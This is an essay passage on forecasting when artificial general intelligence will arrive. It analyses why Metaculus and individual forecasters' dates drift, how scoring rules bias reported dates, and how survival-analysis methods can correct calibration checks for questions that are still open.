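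The stronger question gives clearer evidence that waiting doesn't explain all of the movement in the median. By February 2025 its median was April 2030 and its lower quartile October 2026. If the crowd had spread that first 25% evenly over the months before October 2026, 11% of the probability had elapsed by 30 October 2025, and the aged median was January 2032. If the monthly probability instead rose steadily from zero, 5% had elapsed and the aged median was January 2031. The published median on that day was June 2033, at least 17 months later than waiting explains under either assumption. Waiting also can't explain the change between June and July 2026, when the median moved from February 2033 to November 2030, because waiting can't move a median earlier.

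### What else moves a date

Several causes could push a median later, and each should leave a different trace.

| Cause | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|
| Real news | Dates move in both directions, at about the same time in separate groups of forecasters |
| Stale forecasts | Probability stays on past dates, and the median moves too little, then catches up |
| A changed crowd | The date moves while the same people, asked again, give the same answer |
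| Overlooked steps | Revisions keep going later, above all for milestones with many parts |
| Strict criteria that nobody tests | The date stays a little way ahead of today however good AI gets |
| Scoring that rewards early outcomes first | Dates are too early, but move exactly as their own curves imply |

Stale forecasts and untested criteria could both contribute to the odd shape of the weak question's curve. Stale forecasts could account for the 12% of the June 2026 curve that lies in the past only if forecasts from July 2025 or earlier held about a third of the weight. Under Metaculus's ranking rule, that happens only if roughly 85 people forecast or revised in the next eleven months. The forecaster count rose by fewer than 90 in that time, so this is possible, but only if hardly any earlier forecasters revised, which seems unlikely on a question this well known.

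Untested criteria better explain the same shape. By 2025 the exam questions and word puzzles were no longer the obstacle, but somebody still had to check that one unified system could do them all and also learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from its screen. AI companies gain little from running this test. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a bettor staked 500 units of play money on "no", citing the game and the requirement for a unified system. One bettor's comment is weak evidence, and the market's creator had replaced Metaculus's criteria with the agreement of industry experts, which another participant complained was biased.

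Under the resolution rule, a forecaster who thinks existing systems already qualify can reasonably forecast a peak just ahead of today and also put probability on past dates. Someone might run the test next month, or a panel might rule that a system announced in 2025 met the criteria, which would make the answer a date in the past. Removing the probability on past dates as stale would therefore be a mistake. The excess-drift formula assumes that the event hasn't happened yet, which is uncertain on this question. If it has happened, a steadily receding forecast date would measure how long people wait for a test or a ruling.

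### News or newcomers?

The number of forecasters on the stronger question rose by 242 between February and August 2025, from 1,499 to 1,741. Not all of the new forecasters were among the last to forecast, since others kept revising, but Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, and there were enough new forecasters to determine the forecast date almost by themselves.

Skilled groups have also given very different answers to the same question. 80,000 Hours reports that 33 superforecasters, surveyed in 2022 using the stronger question's definition, gave a median 25% chance of general AI by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team whose members have excellent forecasting records and had studied AI more closely, gave about 28% by 2030. ChatGPT's release between the two surveys explains some of the gap, because Samotsvety's own dates had moved considerably earlier since 2022. The rest of the gap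 suggests that the mix of people on an open platform can move its date by years.

However, changes in who is forecasting cannot explain revisions by the same person. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has listed two of its members' past median forecasts, those of Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, for when AI will match top experts on virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Reading | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Metaculus, general AI |
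|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | mid-2057 |
| Turn of 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 | April 2030 |
| July/August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | July 2032 |
| October/November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | June 2033 |
| January/February 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | 2033 |

From the turn of 2024–25 to the autumn of 2025, all three dates moved later by about three years. Newcomers can't have caused the shift in Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates, and it would be a coincidence if they had caused a shift of the same size in the third. A constant hazard would have moved each date by at most about one year, so most of the shift in Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates is probably excess drift too.

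They attributed these changes partly to evidence about AI and partly to corrections to their own methods. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028 mainly because of an argument from AI benchmarks that Lifland and another researcher, Nikola Jurkovic, were developing, though he suspected that the slowdown in pretraining (the first, largest stage of training a model) had already shaped his intuitions. In November 2025 he wrote that events were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. Lifland moved to 2033 after corrections to the project's forecasting model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. The move to 2035 came from early results of a new model. That model, released as AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did, largely because it assumed smaller speedups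 to AI research before that point. Much of the drift in this series therefore came from forecasters finding faults in their own methods, which is legitimate new information but gives a reader little evidence about AI.

Metaculus tries to record such reasons by letting forecasters vote on "key factors". On 30 October 2025, the leading factor on the question about weak general AI (Anthony, 2020) was a Chinese war over Taiwan, which had 27 votes and supposedly brought the date earlier. The prospect of an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna had 22 votes. A serious factor, AI agents reliably completing chains of more than 50 steps, had one vote.

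*How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, plots the median dates given by about 15 forecasters, most of them named researchers, at four points between 2023 and April 2026. Most dates moved earlier from 2023 to early 2025. During 2025, only Benjamin Todd's moved earlier, while those of the Metaculus crowd, Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and others moved later. Everyone who revised their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

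That so many forecasters changed direction at the same times suggests they were responding to real news, though the sample is less diverse than it looks. Kokotajlo revised his forecast because of Lifland's argument and, in August 2025, endorsed the view of Ryan Greenblatt, who is also on the chart. These forecasters read and persuade each other, so 15 lines that turn together may reflect only two or three independent judgments. FutureSearch also had to stretch its definition of AI that can automate most cognitive work to fit some of their forecasts, and it included only people who had published several precise forecasts.

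In early 2026, every individual forecaster who revised moved to an earlier date, but the weak question's median moved later, from October 2027 to April and then June 2028. In June the stronger question's median was still February 2033, four months earlier than the previous October. Both medians then moved earlier within weeks. A crowd median that gives a lot of weight to old forecasts would stay put while opinion changes, then jump when a burst of activity brings people back. Robotics could also explain the stronger question's lag, since that question requires it and the individuals' definitions mostly don't, but it can't explain the lag in the weak question, which doesn't involve robots.

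### A panel asked twice

A fixed panel like the Forecasting Research Institute's makes it easier to separate the effect of news from the effect of new forecasters joining. When the institute repeated its question on how much AI would matter by 2040, superforecasters' answers rose from 7.50 to 7.89 on the ten-level scale, about twice the experts' rise, while the public's rose by only 0.07. The institute reports that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than one.

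The small average rise is the net effect of large movements in both directions, which an open platform's average would hide. The panel is less useful for studying dates, because the institute did not ask when general AI would arrive until the spring wave, so there is no earlier answer to compare with. With only two waves, the panel would also have missed any swing toward later dates that reversed between them.

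One of the panel's shorter-term forecasts does give a hint about direction. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, tracks the longest software task that models can complete with 80% success, measured by how long the task takes a human. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, and experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours, which was already most of the expected increase.

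### Overlooked steps

The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long a project will take because they imagine it going smoothly and overlook the steps that cause delays. If forecasters in a crowd make this mistake, the crowd's date should move later many times in a row, because they notice each overlooked step only when it causes a delay.

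This mistake is easy to make on both Metaculus questions, because one system has to meet all the conditions at once. Suppose a forecaster gives each of four conditions an even chance of being met by 2030. If the conditions depend on unrelated advances, the chance that all four are met is about 6%. If one advance would meet them all, the chance is 50%. Someone who considers the conditions one at a time and then names a typical date will be much too early in the first case. The stronger question's 2025 shift may partly be a correction of this kind, as forecasters noticed how far robotics lagged behind language models, but Metaculus doesn't publish reasons that could confirm it.

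The AI Futures Project originally overlooked the time needed to retrain an AI system after researchers discover a better algorithm. Adding it to the model lengthened the predicted takeoff, the period between automated coding and far more capable AI. In their August 2026 revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore adjusted for steps that nobody had thought of yet. Lifland had done so before. When an earlier model gave December 2028 as the median for a superhuman coder, he put his own median at 2030, and he now thinks that 2030 looks more accurate. Halstead lowered the new model's probability of automated coding by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, partly because of unknown obstacles. A sound forecaster should adjust for the planning fallacy in this way, once and in advance, which leaves no reason to expect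 further drift.

The record since 2020 counts against the planning fallacy as the main force behind AI forecasts. The largest shifts, in 2022–23 and 2026, were toward earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts of the preceding 18 months against outcomes and found that superforecasters and the public had expected far too little progress and AI experts somewhat too little. Only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and their six-month predictions tended to come true in six to 18 months. Todd says he also underestimated progress, although he was the only person on FutureSearch's chart whose forecast had moved earlier during 2025. On that evidence, the 2025 shift toward later dates was in the wrong direction.

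Later in 2026, the AI Futures Project also moved its dates earlier. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February the group put real progress at about two-thirds of the pace in its scenario. In April, Kokotajlo moved to earlier dates in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimated progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace and gave slightly earlier dates. Those dates explicitly assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown, which had been unclear before. Some of the movement toward earlier dates in this series may therefore come from the new definition.

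The largest revision came after METR's report of 5 November 2026, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), where they calculated that this acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now expect an AI that outperforms the best human research teams to arrive in 2027, again assuming no deliberate slowdown, whereas Lifland's median had been about 2030. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than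 benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is widening.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that dates should move earlier but thought many forecasters should have moved them sooner. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he wrote that many of the revisions looked like people "fixing their failure to update previously", since the companies had already been describing their pace. The momentum test in the previous section could check for this underreaction if these forecasters published monthly curves. In the spring, FutureSearch's author came close to acknowledging it, remarking that good Bayesians can't predict their next update but also reporting a feeling about which way the next one would go.

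### Scoring that rewards early outcomes first

Metaculus awards points soon after a question resolves, so forecasters who correctly expect a milestone soon are rewarded years or even decades before those who correctly expect a long wait. Both general-AI questions can stay open until about 2200. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, prove that this difference gives impatient forecasters an incentive to report earlier dates than they believe.

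Their proof uses the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the squared distance between the forecast's cumulative curve and the outcome at every date. It gives an honest forecaster the best expected score. But if a forecaster values a score received after t years at only e^(−rt) of its worth today, the curve that maximises their expected reward is

G(t) = F(t) × E[ e^(−rT) | T ≤ t ] / E[ e^(−rT) ]

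where F is the curve they believe, T the date of the event and r their discount rate. In effect, the probability of each date shrinks by the factor e^(−rt), and the forecaster scales the whole curve back up to 100%. G is never lower than F, so the reported curve always leans early.

The forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the 20 years from 2027 has its median at the start of 2037. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the best curve to report has its median in August 2034. If five years pass without the event, the honest median moves two and a half years later, to mid-2039, while the reported median moves three and a half years later, to early 2038. This incentive therefore produces more drift than honest forecasting does.

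The excess-drift formula won't detect this effect of scoring, however. Reweighting by e^(−rt) and then cutting off the past gives the same curve as doing the two in the opposite order, so the 2032 report is exactly the 2027 report with the intervening five years cut off. As with a crowd that has the wrong hazard, the error shows up only in how many milestones happen. Scoring therefore can't account for the 17 or more months of excess drift on the stronger question in 2025, or for the return in 2026. At most, it made both dates too early throughout.

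To test whether forecasters respond to the incentive, Hoga and Lehmann compared 775 yes-or-no Metaculus questions whose answer arrives on a scheduled day, such as an election, with 798 where a "yes" can come at any time before the deadline, such as a resignation. When forecasters said 25%, the event happened 23.2% of the time on the scheduled questions and 17.1% on the others. The same 202 forecasters were well calibrated on the scheduled questions but gave probabilities that were too high on the unscheduled ones, and the difference remained after reweighting to balance the topics. On the unscheduled questions, the average forecast was 79% for events that happened 70% of the time.

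The miscalibration looks real, but impatience is a doubtful explanation for it. The median forecast horizon was 118 days. For events that happen 30% of the time, forecasters said 36.4% on unscheduled questions and 32.9% on scheduled ones. Under Hoga and Lehmann's formula, impatience would produce that gap only if forecasters valued points now about 17% more than points at the end of a question lasting about four months, and few people discount the near future so steeply. A simpler explanation is that people expect things to change sooner than they do. Hoga and Lehmann acknowledge that a cognitive bias could produce the same result, but think it unlikely, because forecasts were too low on the few questions that asked whether something would not happen. That evidence doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because someone who overrates the chance of change will also underrate the chance that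 things stay the same.

The incentive should be much stronger on questions that last for decades, but Hoga and Lehmann could include hardly any because most are still open. Their preferred remedy is to replace "when" questions with a series of "will it have happened by" questions and award points at each deadline, whatever the outcome. This loses some of the detail in a full forecast curve. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *On the evaluation of time-to-event, survival time and first passage time forecasts*, keep the curve and score it on a set evaluation date against either the date of the event or the evaluation date, whichever comes first. They prove that honest forecasting remains the best policy under suitable scoring rules. A platform could then award points every year on a question that closes in 2200, so forecasters would not have to wait until it closed. This would not change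 the informal rewards. As Hoga and Lehmann note, a public figure whose bold prediction soon comes true gains a reputation at once.

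## Calibration when most questions are still open

Drift tests can fail to detect that a crowd's dates are all too early, so checking for that error requires comparing forecasts with outcomes. Most milestone questions have not resolved yet, and the ones that have are a biased sample.

### Where an outcome falls on its curve

An analyst compares a date forecast with what happened by reading the height of its cumulative curve at the date of the event. Statisticians call this outcome value the probability integral transform. On the mid-2025 Moon forecast, it would be 0.43 for a landing at the end of 2028 and 0.75 for a landing in August 2031.

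Over many calibrated forecasts, the outcome values spread evenly from 0 to 1. A value below 0.3 means that the event came before the date by which the crowd gave it a 30% chance, which happens 30% of the time when forecasts are calibrated. The same holds for every other probability, so a tenth of the values lie below 0.1, another tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. Half of the outcomes fall between the first and third quartiles of their forecasts.

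Each outcome value is calculated from its own question's forecast curve, so one test can combine unrelated questions. *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (2018) illustrates this with four cancer patients who had very different predicted survival curves. Their deaths had outcome values of about 0.15, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.87, one in each quarter of the scale. The same test can include a patient who outlived a short forecast and one who died early on a long forecast.

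The pattern of the values also suggests what is wrong with the forecasts. Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022) explain in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* that values pile up at both ends of the scale when the curves are too narrow, and in the middle when they are too wide. A consistent bias tilts the values to one side. For dates, too many values near 1 mean the crowd's dates were too early, and too many near 0 mean they were too late. Bosse and colleagues advise against formal tests of evenness in most applied work, because forecasts are often correlated. They also warn that an even spread doesn't guarantee good forecasts, since different faults can cancel out.

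### Sharpness and two scores

Calibration alone is not hard to achieve. A forecaster could collect the waiting times of many past milestones, combine them into one probability distribution and submit it for every new question. These forecasts would be calibrated as long as future milestones resembled past ones, but they would not help anyone tell a near milestone from a distant one.

Those forecasts lack sharpness, which is how tightly a forecast concentrates its probability. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeats the standard advice to seek the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated, because a calibrated forecast can be uninformative and a sharp but uncalibrated one is untrustworthy. An analyst can measure sharpness while every question is open because it depends only on the forecast curve, but measuring calibration requires outcomes.

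Two common scores reward both qualities in a single number. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, and higher is better. For a continuous date curve, it uses the probability density at the date of the event. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which Hoga and Lehmann used in their proof, depends on the whole cumulative curve F:

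CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ T})² dx

where T is the date of the event and 1{x ≥ T} is 0 before it and 1 from then on. Lower is better.

Suppose three hypothetical forecasters spread their probability for a milestone over five years as follows, and the milestone happens in 2029. The CRPS here uses the cumulative probability at the end of each year.

| | Nora | Omar | Pia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0% | 30% | 20% |
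| 2028 | 30% | 0% | 20% |
| 2029 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 2030 | 30% | 0% | 20% |
| 2031 | 0% | 30% | 20% |
| Log score (higher is better) | −0.92 | −0.92 | −1.61 |
| CRPS in years (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

Nora's cumulative probabilities are 0%, 30%, 70%, 100% and 100%, and a perfect forecast would have had 0%, 0%, 100%, 100% and 100%. Two of the five differ, each by 30 points, so her CRPS is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Omar has the same log score because he also gave 2029 a 40% chance, and the log score depends only on the probability given to the correct year. His CRPS is twice Nora's because he put his other 60% further from 2029. Omar's CRPS is only slightly better than that of Pia, who spread her probability evenly, but his log score is much better.

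Nora gave 2031 no chance, so if the milestone had come that year, her log score would have been minus infinity. Metaculus uses the log score for date questions and, according to its *Scores FAQ*, prevents such scores by adding a uniform density of 0.01 to every curve. When an event comes after the end of a question's range, Metaculus scores the forecast as an answer to the yes-or-no question of whether that would happen. On a fusion question whose range ends in 2100, a forecast would earn the same points whether the first plant came in 2101 or never.

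The CRPS penalizes bad misses less. Divided by the length of the range, it is the average Brier score of all the threshold probabilities on the curve. In its review of AI questions, Metaculus used this version to put questions about dates and numbers on the same scale as yes-or-no questions. Nora's average is 0.18 / 5 = 0.036. But this average depends on how wide a range the question's author chose. Adding ten years to the end of the range would lower Nora's average to 0.012, even with the same forecast and outcome. Without the division, as Bosse and colleagues point out, quantities with a larger spread dominate the average, so a few questions about distant milestones could outweigh dozens about near ones.

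Neither score can be computed for a question that is still open, and excluding open questions causes a bigger problem than the choice of score.

### Why the first outcomes look early

Suppose 1,000 milestone questions open at the start of 2027, and a perfectly calibrated crowd spreads its probability on each one evenly over the 20 years to the end of 2046. By the start of 2032, about 250 milestones have happened, all before their forecasts' lower quartiles, so their outcome values are all below 0.25. An analyst who scores only these 250 will conclude that the crowd's dates are much too late.

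Now suppose the crowd makes the same forecasts but the milestones are really spread over 40 years, so its dates are much too early. Only about 125 milestones have happened by 2032. Their outcome values also lie below 0.25, so the analyst again concludes that the dates are too late. The resolved questions look the same in both cases except for their number.

Checking calibration only on questions that have already resolved produces surprisingly-early bias. In *X-CAL*, Goldstein, Han and colleagues (2021) describe the same effect in medical data, where even the true survival curve gives outcome values skewed toward 0 if the analyst uses only patients whose event has already happened. The remaining patients or questions are censored, meaning we know only that the event had not happened when observation ended. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes*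 (2024) notes that if an analyst counts the observed outcomes in each tenth of the scale as a share of all cases, the ten shares add up to one minus the censored fraction instead of to one.

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, gives an example from geology. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published the chances of large earthquakes in California over the following 30 years. In 2019 the magnitude 7.1 Ridgecrest earthquake struck an area where the forecast gave less than a 10% chance of anything above 6.7. Counting such surprises now makes the forecast look too low, because the areas that have stayed quiet cannot count in its favour until 2038.

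Lehmann then simulated 100,000 independent events. Each had its own bell-shaped distribution of possible dates and a random deadline, and a perfect forecaster stated the true probability that the event would happen by its deadline. Lehmann sampled the data after each tenth of the simulated period, using only the events whose outcome was already settled. In the first nine samples, these events happened more often than the forecaster had said. The forecasts matched the outcomes only in the last sample, when every deadline had passed.

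Real data from Metaculus show a smaller effect in the same direction. Lehmann collected 435,259 forecasts by 12,795 people on 2,018 yes-or-no events whose outcomes were settled by August 2024. Thirty-five of the events had deadlines after that date and were in the data only because they had already happened. One question, on whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul, could have stayed open until September 2026. Including these 35 events, 1.7% of the total, raised the observed frequency for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points.

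The size of the difference is plausible. About 30% of Metaculus yes-or-no questions resolve "yes", so adding 35 questions that are certain to resolve "yes" to the other 1,983 should raise the frequency by about 1.2 points, or somewhat more if those 35 received extra forecasts. Lehmann reports that the difference is statistically significant, but this adds little because including only events that have happened cannot lower the frequency. The effect is small here because most yes-or-no questions on Metaculus have short deadlines. On date questions, where most of the sample may still be open, it can dominate the result.

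The bias is instead toward "no" on questions that can only resolve early as "no". In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a 2021 question asking whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so anyone who sees the question in a 2025 set of resolved questions can deduce that the answer is "no". They found that at least 3.8% of one published set of test questions, and at least 10% of another, had resolved early in this way. A language model can exploit this if it knows when the test takes place.

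### Forty-one AI date questions

Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, showed how much the open questions matter in a study of the 259 AI questions then on Metaculus, 41 of which asked for a date. For each question, Dillon used the community prediction a quarter of the way from the opening date to the closing date, which excluded late forecasts made when the answer was already obvious.

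Seven of the 41 questions had resolved. Six of the seven milestones came before the crowd's median date, and five of those six came before its lower quartile. Calibrated forecasts would put three or four before the median and about two before the lower quartile. On this evidence, the crowd was far too cautious about AI.

Dillon suspected a selection effect, so the study also counted how many of all 41 questions the crowd had expected to resolve by then. The table's third column gives the number of questions in each range multiplied by the range's midpoint.

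| Chance the crowd gave to resolution by the time of the study | Questions | Events implied | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% or more | 5 | 4.4 | 2 |
| 50–75% | 2 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 25–50% | 4 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Under 25% | 30 | unclear | 3 |

The crowd gave 11 questions at least a 25% chance of having resolved. If those chances were accurate, about seven of the events should have happened, but only four did. The crowd now looks too early on AI, although the data include the same seven events that had made it look too late. The last row doesn't show whether the crowd was too early, because Dillon had only the quartiles of each forecast. Some of its 30 questions may have had a 20% chance and others less than 1%.

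Four events instead of the expected seven is weak evidence of bias. If the midpoints are right and the questions are independent, a calibrated crowd would see four or fewer events about 3% of the time. If the true chances lie at the bottom of each range, the expected number falls to 5.75, and four or fewer events would happen about 20% of the time. Dillon also reports comments suggesting that one of the five most probable questions should perhaps have resolved already. Counting it as a fifth event would raise the 3% to 12%.

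Other open questions may have the same problem. The author of many of the AI questions told Dillon that he meant to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but 18 months later he had not done so. Slow resolution will make even a perfect crowd seem to have expected too much.

Dillon's yes-or-no questions also suggest that the crowd expected too much progress. Another 41 questions asked whether some development in AI would happen by a deadline. The crowd's median forecasts add up to about 17.5 expected events, but 11 occurred. Surprisingly-early bias can't explain this shortfall, because it would have added "yes" answers. If the questions were independent and the crowd were calibrated, 11 or fewer events would occur 2.5% of the time. With lower-quartile forecasts instead of the median, the expected number is 13.7 and the chance of 11 or fewer rises to 25%.

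Dillon warns that the 2.5% is too low, because a fast or slow year for AI affects many questions at once. The questions also had a median horizon of only 77 days, so they are weak evidence about forecasts of dates decades away. Some questions resolved "no" for reasons other than slow progress. In one case nobody seemed to have attempted the task, and in another the developers met the technical requirement but had not submitted the work to a journal, which was a condition of the question.

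Eight of the 16 questions about quantities showed faster or less safe progress than forecast, and the other eight showed slower or safer progress. But only two outcomes fell between the crowd's quartiles, where calibrated forecasts would put about eight. If the forecasts were calibrated and the questions independent, the chance of two or fewer would be 0.2%. The crowd's distributions were much too narrow, which can't be seen from an average error near zero.

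### Keeping only forecasts whose deadline has passed

The simplest correction removes every question whose answer could still have been pending when the data were collected. Lehmann recommends it, as do Paleka and colleagues, who would keep only questions where an evaluator could already check every possible outcome. It takes four steps:

1. Fix the date on which the data collection ends.
2. Record the latest date on which each question was scheduled to resolve, ignoring when it did resolve.
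3. Remove every question scheduled to resolve after the collection date, including those that already have an answer.
4. Compare the remaining forecasts with their outcomes.

Questions whose answers are in the data only because they came early make forecasts look too low, so it is better to discard them even though this leaves less data. According to Lehmann, Metaculus already adjusts for this surprisingly-early bias in its public track record. Hoga and Lehmann also removed such questions before finding that forecasters gave too high a probability to events without a fixed date. Keeping them would have hidden part of that error.

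The method assumes that question writers set deadlines in advance and don't move them in response to news, and that the platform resolves questions promptly. If moderators settle obvious "yes" answers quickly but leave unclear cases open for months past the deadline, the remaining data will again contain too many "yes" outcomes.

Using only questions whose deadlines have passed fails when hardly any deadlines have passed. A date question about general AI that runs to 2200 would become usable only in 2200. The yes-or-no questions that remain are mainly short ones. In Hoga and Lehmann's data, the average horizon was 227 days and only a handful of forecasts reached seven years ahead. These questions can't test calibration over 20 years, and good calibration over shorter periods doesn't establish it.

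### Scoring at fixed horizons

A date curve contains forecasts for many deadlines, and some of those may have passed even though the question itself is open. An analyst can therefore ask what the crowd expected to happen within one or two years of the forecast and compare that with what did happen. The steps are:

1. Choose the horizons before looking at any outcomes, for example one and two years.
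2. Choose a date at which to read each forecast, such as three months after the question opened.
3. Remove any probability on dates already past and read the threshold probability for the date one horizon later.
4. Keep only forecasts made at least one full horizon before data collection ended, whether or not the event has happened.
5. Count the event as "yes" if it happened within the horizon and "no" otherwise, then compare the frequency with the average forecast, or calculate Brier scores.

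For example, ten invented date questions have the following results at the end of 2026. Their ranges all run to 2050, so the deadline filter would exclude every one.

| Question | Years from forecast to end of 2026 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | after 4.5 years |
| B | 6 | still open |
| C | 5 | after 1.5 years |
| D | 5 | still open |
| E | 4 | after 2.5 years |
| F | 4 | still open |
| G | 3 | still open |
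| H | 3 | still open |
| I | 2 | after 0.5 years |
| J | 2 | still open |

At a three-year horizon, questions A to H qualify. The events in C and E happened within three years, so the observed frequency is 2 in 8, or 25%. Question A counts as "no" because its event took four and a half years. Question I doesn't qualify, even though its event happened within three years, because the forecast was made only two years before the end of 2026. An analyst who kept question I but left out J because J's outcome is unknown would get 3 in 9, or 33%.

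Kvamme and Borgan (2019) give the formal reason in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*. They studied cases in which, as on a forecasting platform, the length of each case's observation period is known. Suppose the evaluator keeps early events but drops unfinished cases. Among cases whose observation period is too short to cover the forecast period, only those where the event happened are then counted, so a forecast that the event is certain gets the best score.

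Kvamme and Borgan met the problem in data from a music-streaming service, where the task was to predict when customers would cancel. They compared a method that handled unfinished cases properly with one that removed them and so overestimated cancellations. The biased method did better at long horizons on the standard score, which gives extra weight to finished cases to make up for unfinished ones. Their own version applies the fourth step above and needs no such weights, because the length of every observation period is known.

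The horizon must be set by calendar dates, not by how long the event took. Hoga and Lehmann warn that grouping forecasts by observed waiting time reintroduces surprisingly-early bias, because the shortest waits belong to events that came sooner than expected. This affects another of Dillon's studies, *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, which covered 798 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. The community prediction was very well calibrated less than a year before resolution, but events happened less often than forecast when resolution was further off. Dillon measured the horizon as the time from the forecast to the question's resolution. Early events shorten that time, which moves "yes" answers into the short-horizon group and leaves a larger share of "no" answers in the longer ones. Part of the decline in calibration at longer horizons would therefore appear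 even if the crowd's forecasts were perfect.

Metaculus follows a related principle when it awards points. It averages a forecaster's score over a question's whole scheduled period, and if the question resolves early, the remaining days count as zero. Without those zeros, someone forecasting whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030 could expect a better score by starting near 100% and dropping later, because the question can resolve early only as "yes". Each day's weight has to be fixed before the outcome is known.

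Fixed horizons make it possible to test open questions, but only when there are forecasts for the chosen horizon. The California earthquake forecast gave only a total probability for 30 years. Lehmann suggests that an analyst who can't wait could assume a constant yearly risk. A 10% chance over 30 years would imply about a 4% chance in the first 11 years, which covers the period up to Ridgecrest. If the true risk rises over time, this assumption makes the early forecast too high. Lehmann advises asking forecasters for a curve from the start, which avoids the need for this assumption.

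The method also assumes that outcomes are available when the horizon ends, so unresolved disputes count as "no". It tests only the early part of the curve. If a crowd gives 50 milestones a 2% chance each of happening within two years, one event is expected, and seeing none or two is almost no evidence about whether the medians in the 2040s are reasonable. *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* points out that calibration at one horizon doesn't imply calibration at another. For a distant milestone, the horizons that matter most are the last to become testable.

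### Treating open questions as censored

Questions I and J were observed for two years, but the three-year test excludes both. Medical researchers face the same problem with patients who join a trial late, and they usually solve it with the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which divides time into steps and uses each case for as long as it was observed.

At each time when an event happens, the analyst counts the cases still under observation just before it, n, and the events at that time, d. The estimated chance of getting through that moment without the event is 1 − d/n. Multiplying these chances gives the estimated survival function:

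S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … for all event times up to t

The ten questions give these steps:

| Event after | Questions under observation | Chance of getting past this point | Chance of no event so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 years | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 1.5 years | 9 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 2.5 years | 7 | 6/7 | 69% |
| 4.5 years | 3 | 2/3 | 46% |

Question J is under observation at half a year and at a year and a half, then drops out after two years and counts as neither an event nor a failure. The estimated chance of the event is 31% within three years and 54% within five. Assuming that the event never happens for the open questions would give 40% at any horizon beyond four and a half years, and ignoring those questions would give 100%.

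The analyst tests the crowd by comparing these figures with the crowd's average threshold probabilities for the same horizons. If the crowd had given the ten events an average 45% chance within three years, against an estimate of 31%, its dates would look too early, although ten questions are too few to establish that. Comparing averages can also hide errors, because a crowd may be too high on some questions and too low on others. *Data mining for censored time-to-event data* (2014), which predicts heart disease from health records, therefore sorts patients into groups by predicted risk and calculates a separate Kaplan–Meier estimate for each group. *Tutorial on survival modeling with applications to omics data* (2023) does the same for the five-year survival of breast cancer patients in four groups. Date questions could be grouped by the crowd's probability that the event happens within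 the horizon, such as 0–25%, 25–50%, 50–75% and 75–100%.

Lehmann doubts that survival methods suit forecasting questions, because they are usually applied to a population such as patients or machine parts, while a platform's questions concern unrelated events. Grouping questions by forecast partly answers this objection, since calibration is itself a claim about unrelated events that share only a stated probability. But the objection still applies at long horizons, where a few old questions have to represent all the others.

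*Conformalized Survival Distributions* (2024) names the two assumptions under which a Kaplan–Meier curve is itself calibrated in large samples. The cases must be exchangeable, meaning that nothing distinguishes those used to draw the curve from those it is applied to. Censoring must also be independent of the event, meaning that the reason observation ended is unrelated to how near the event was.

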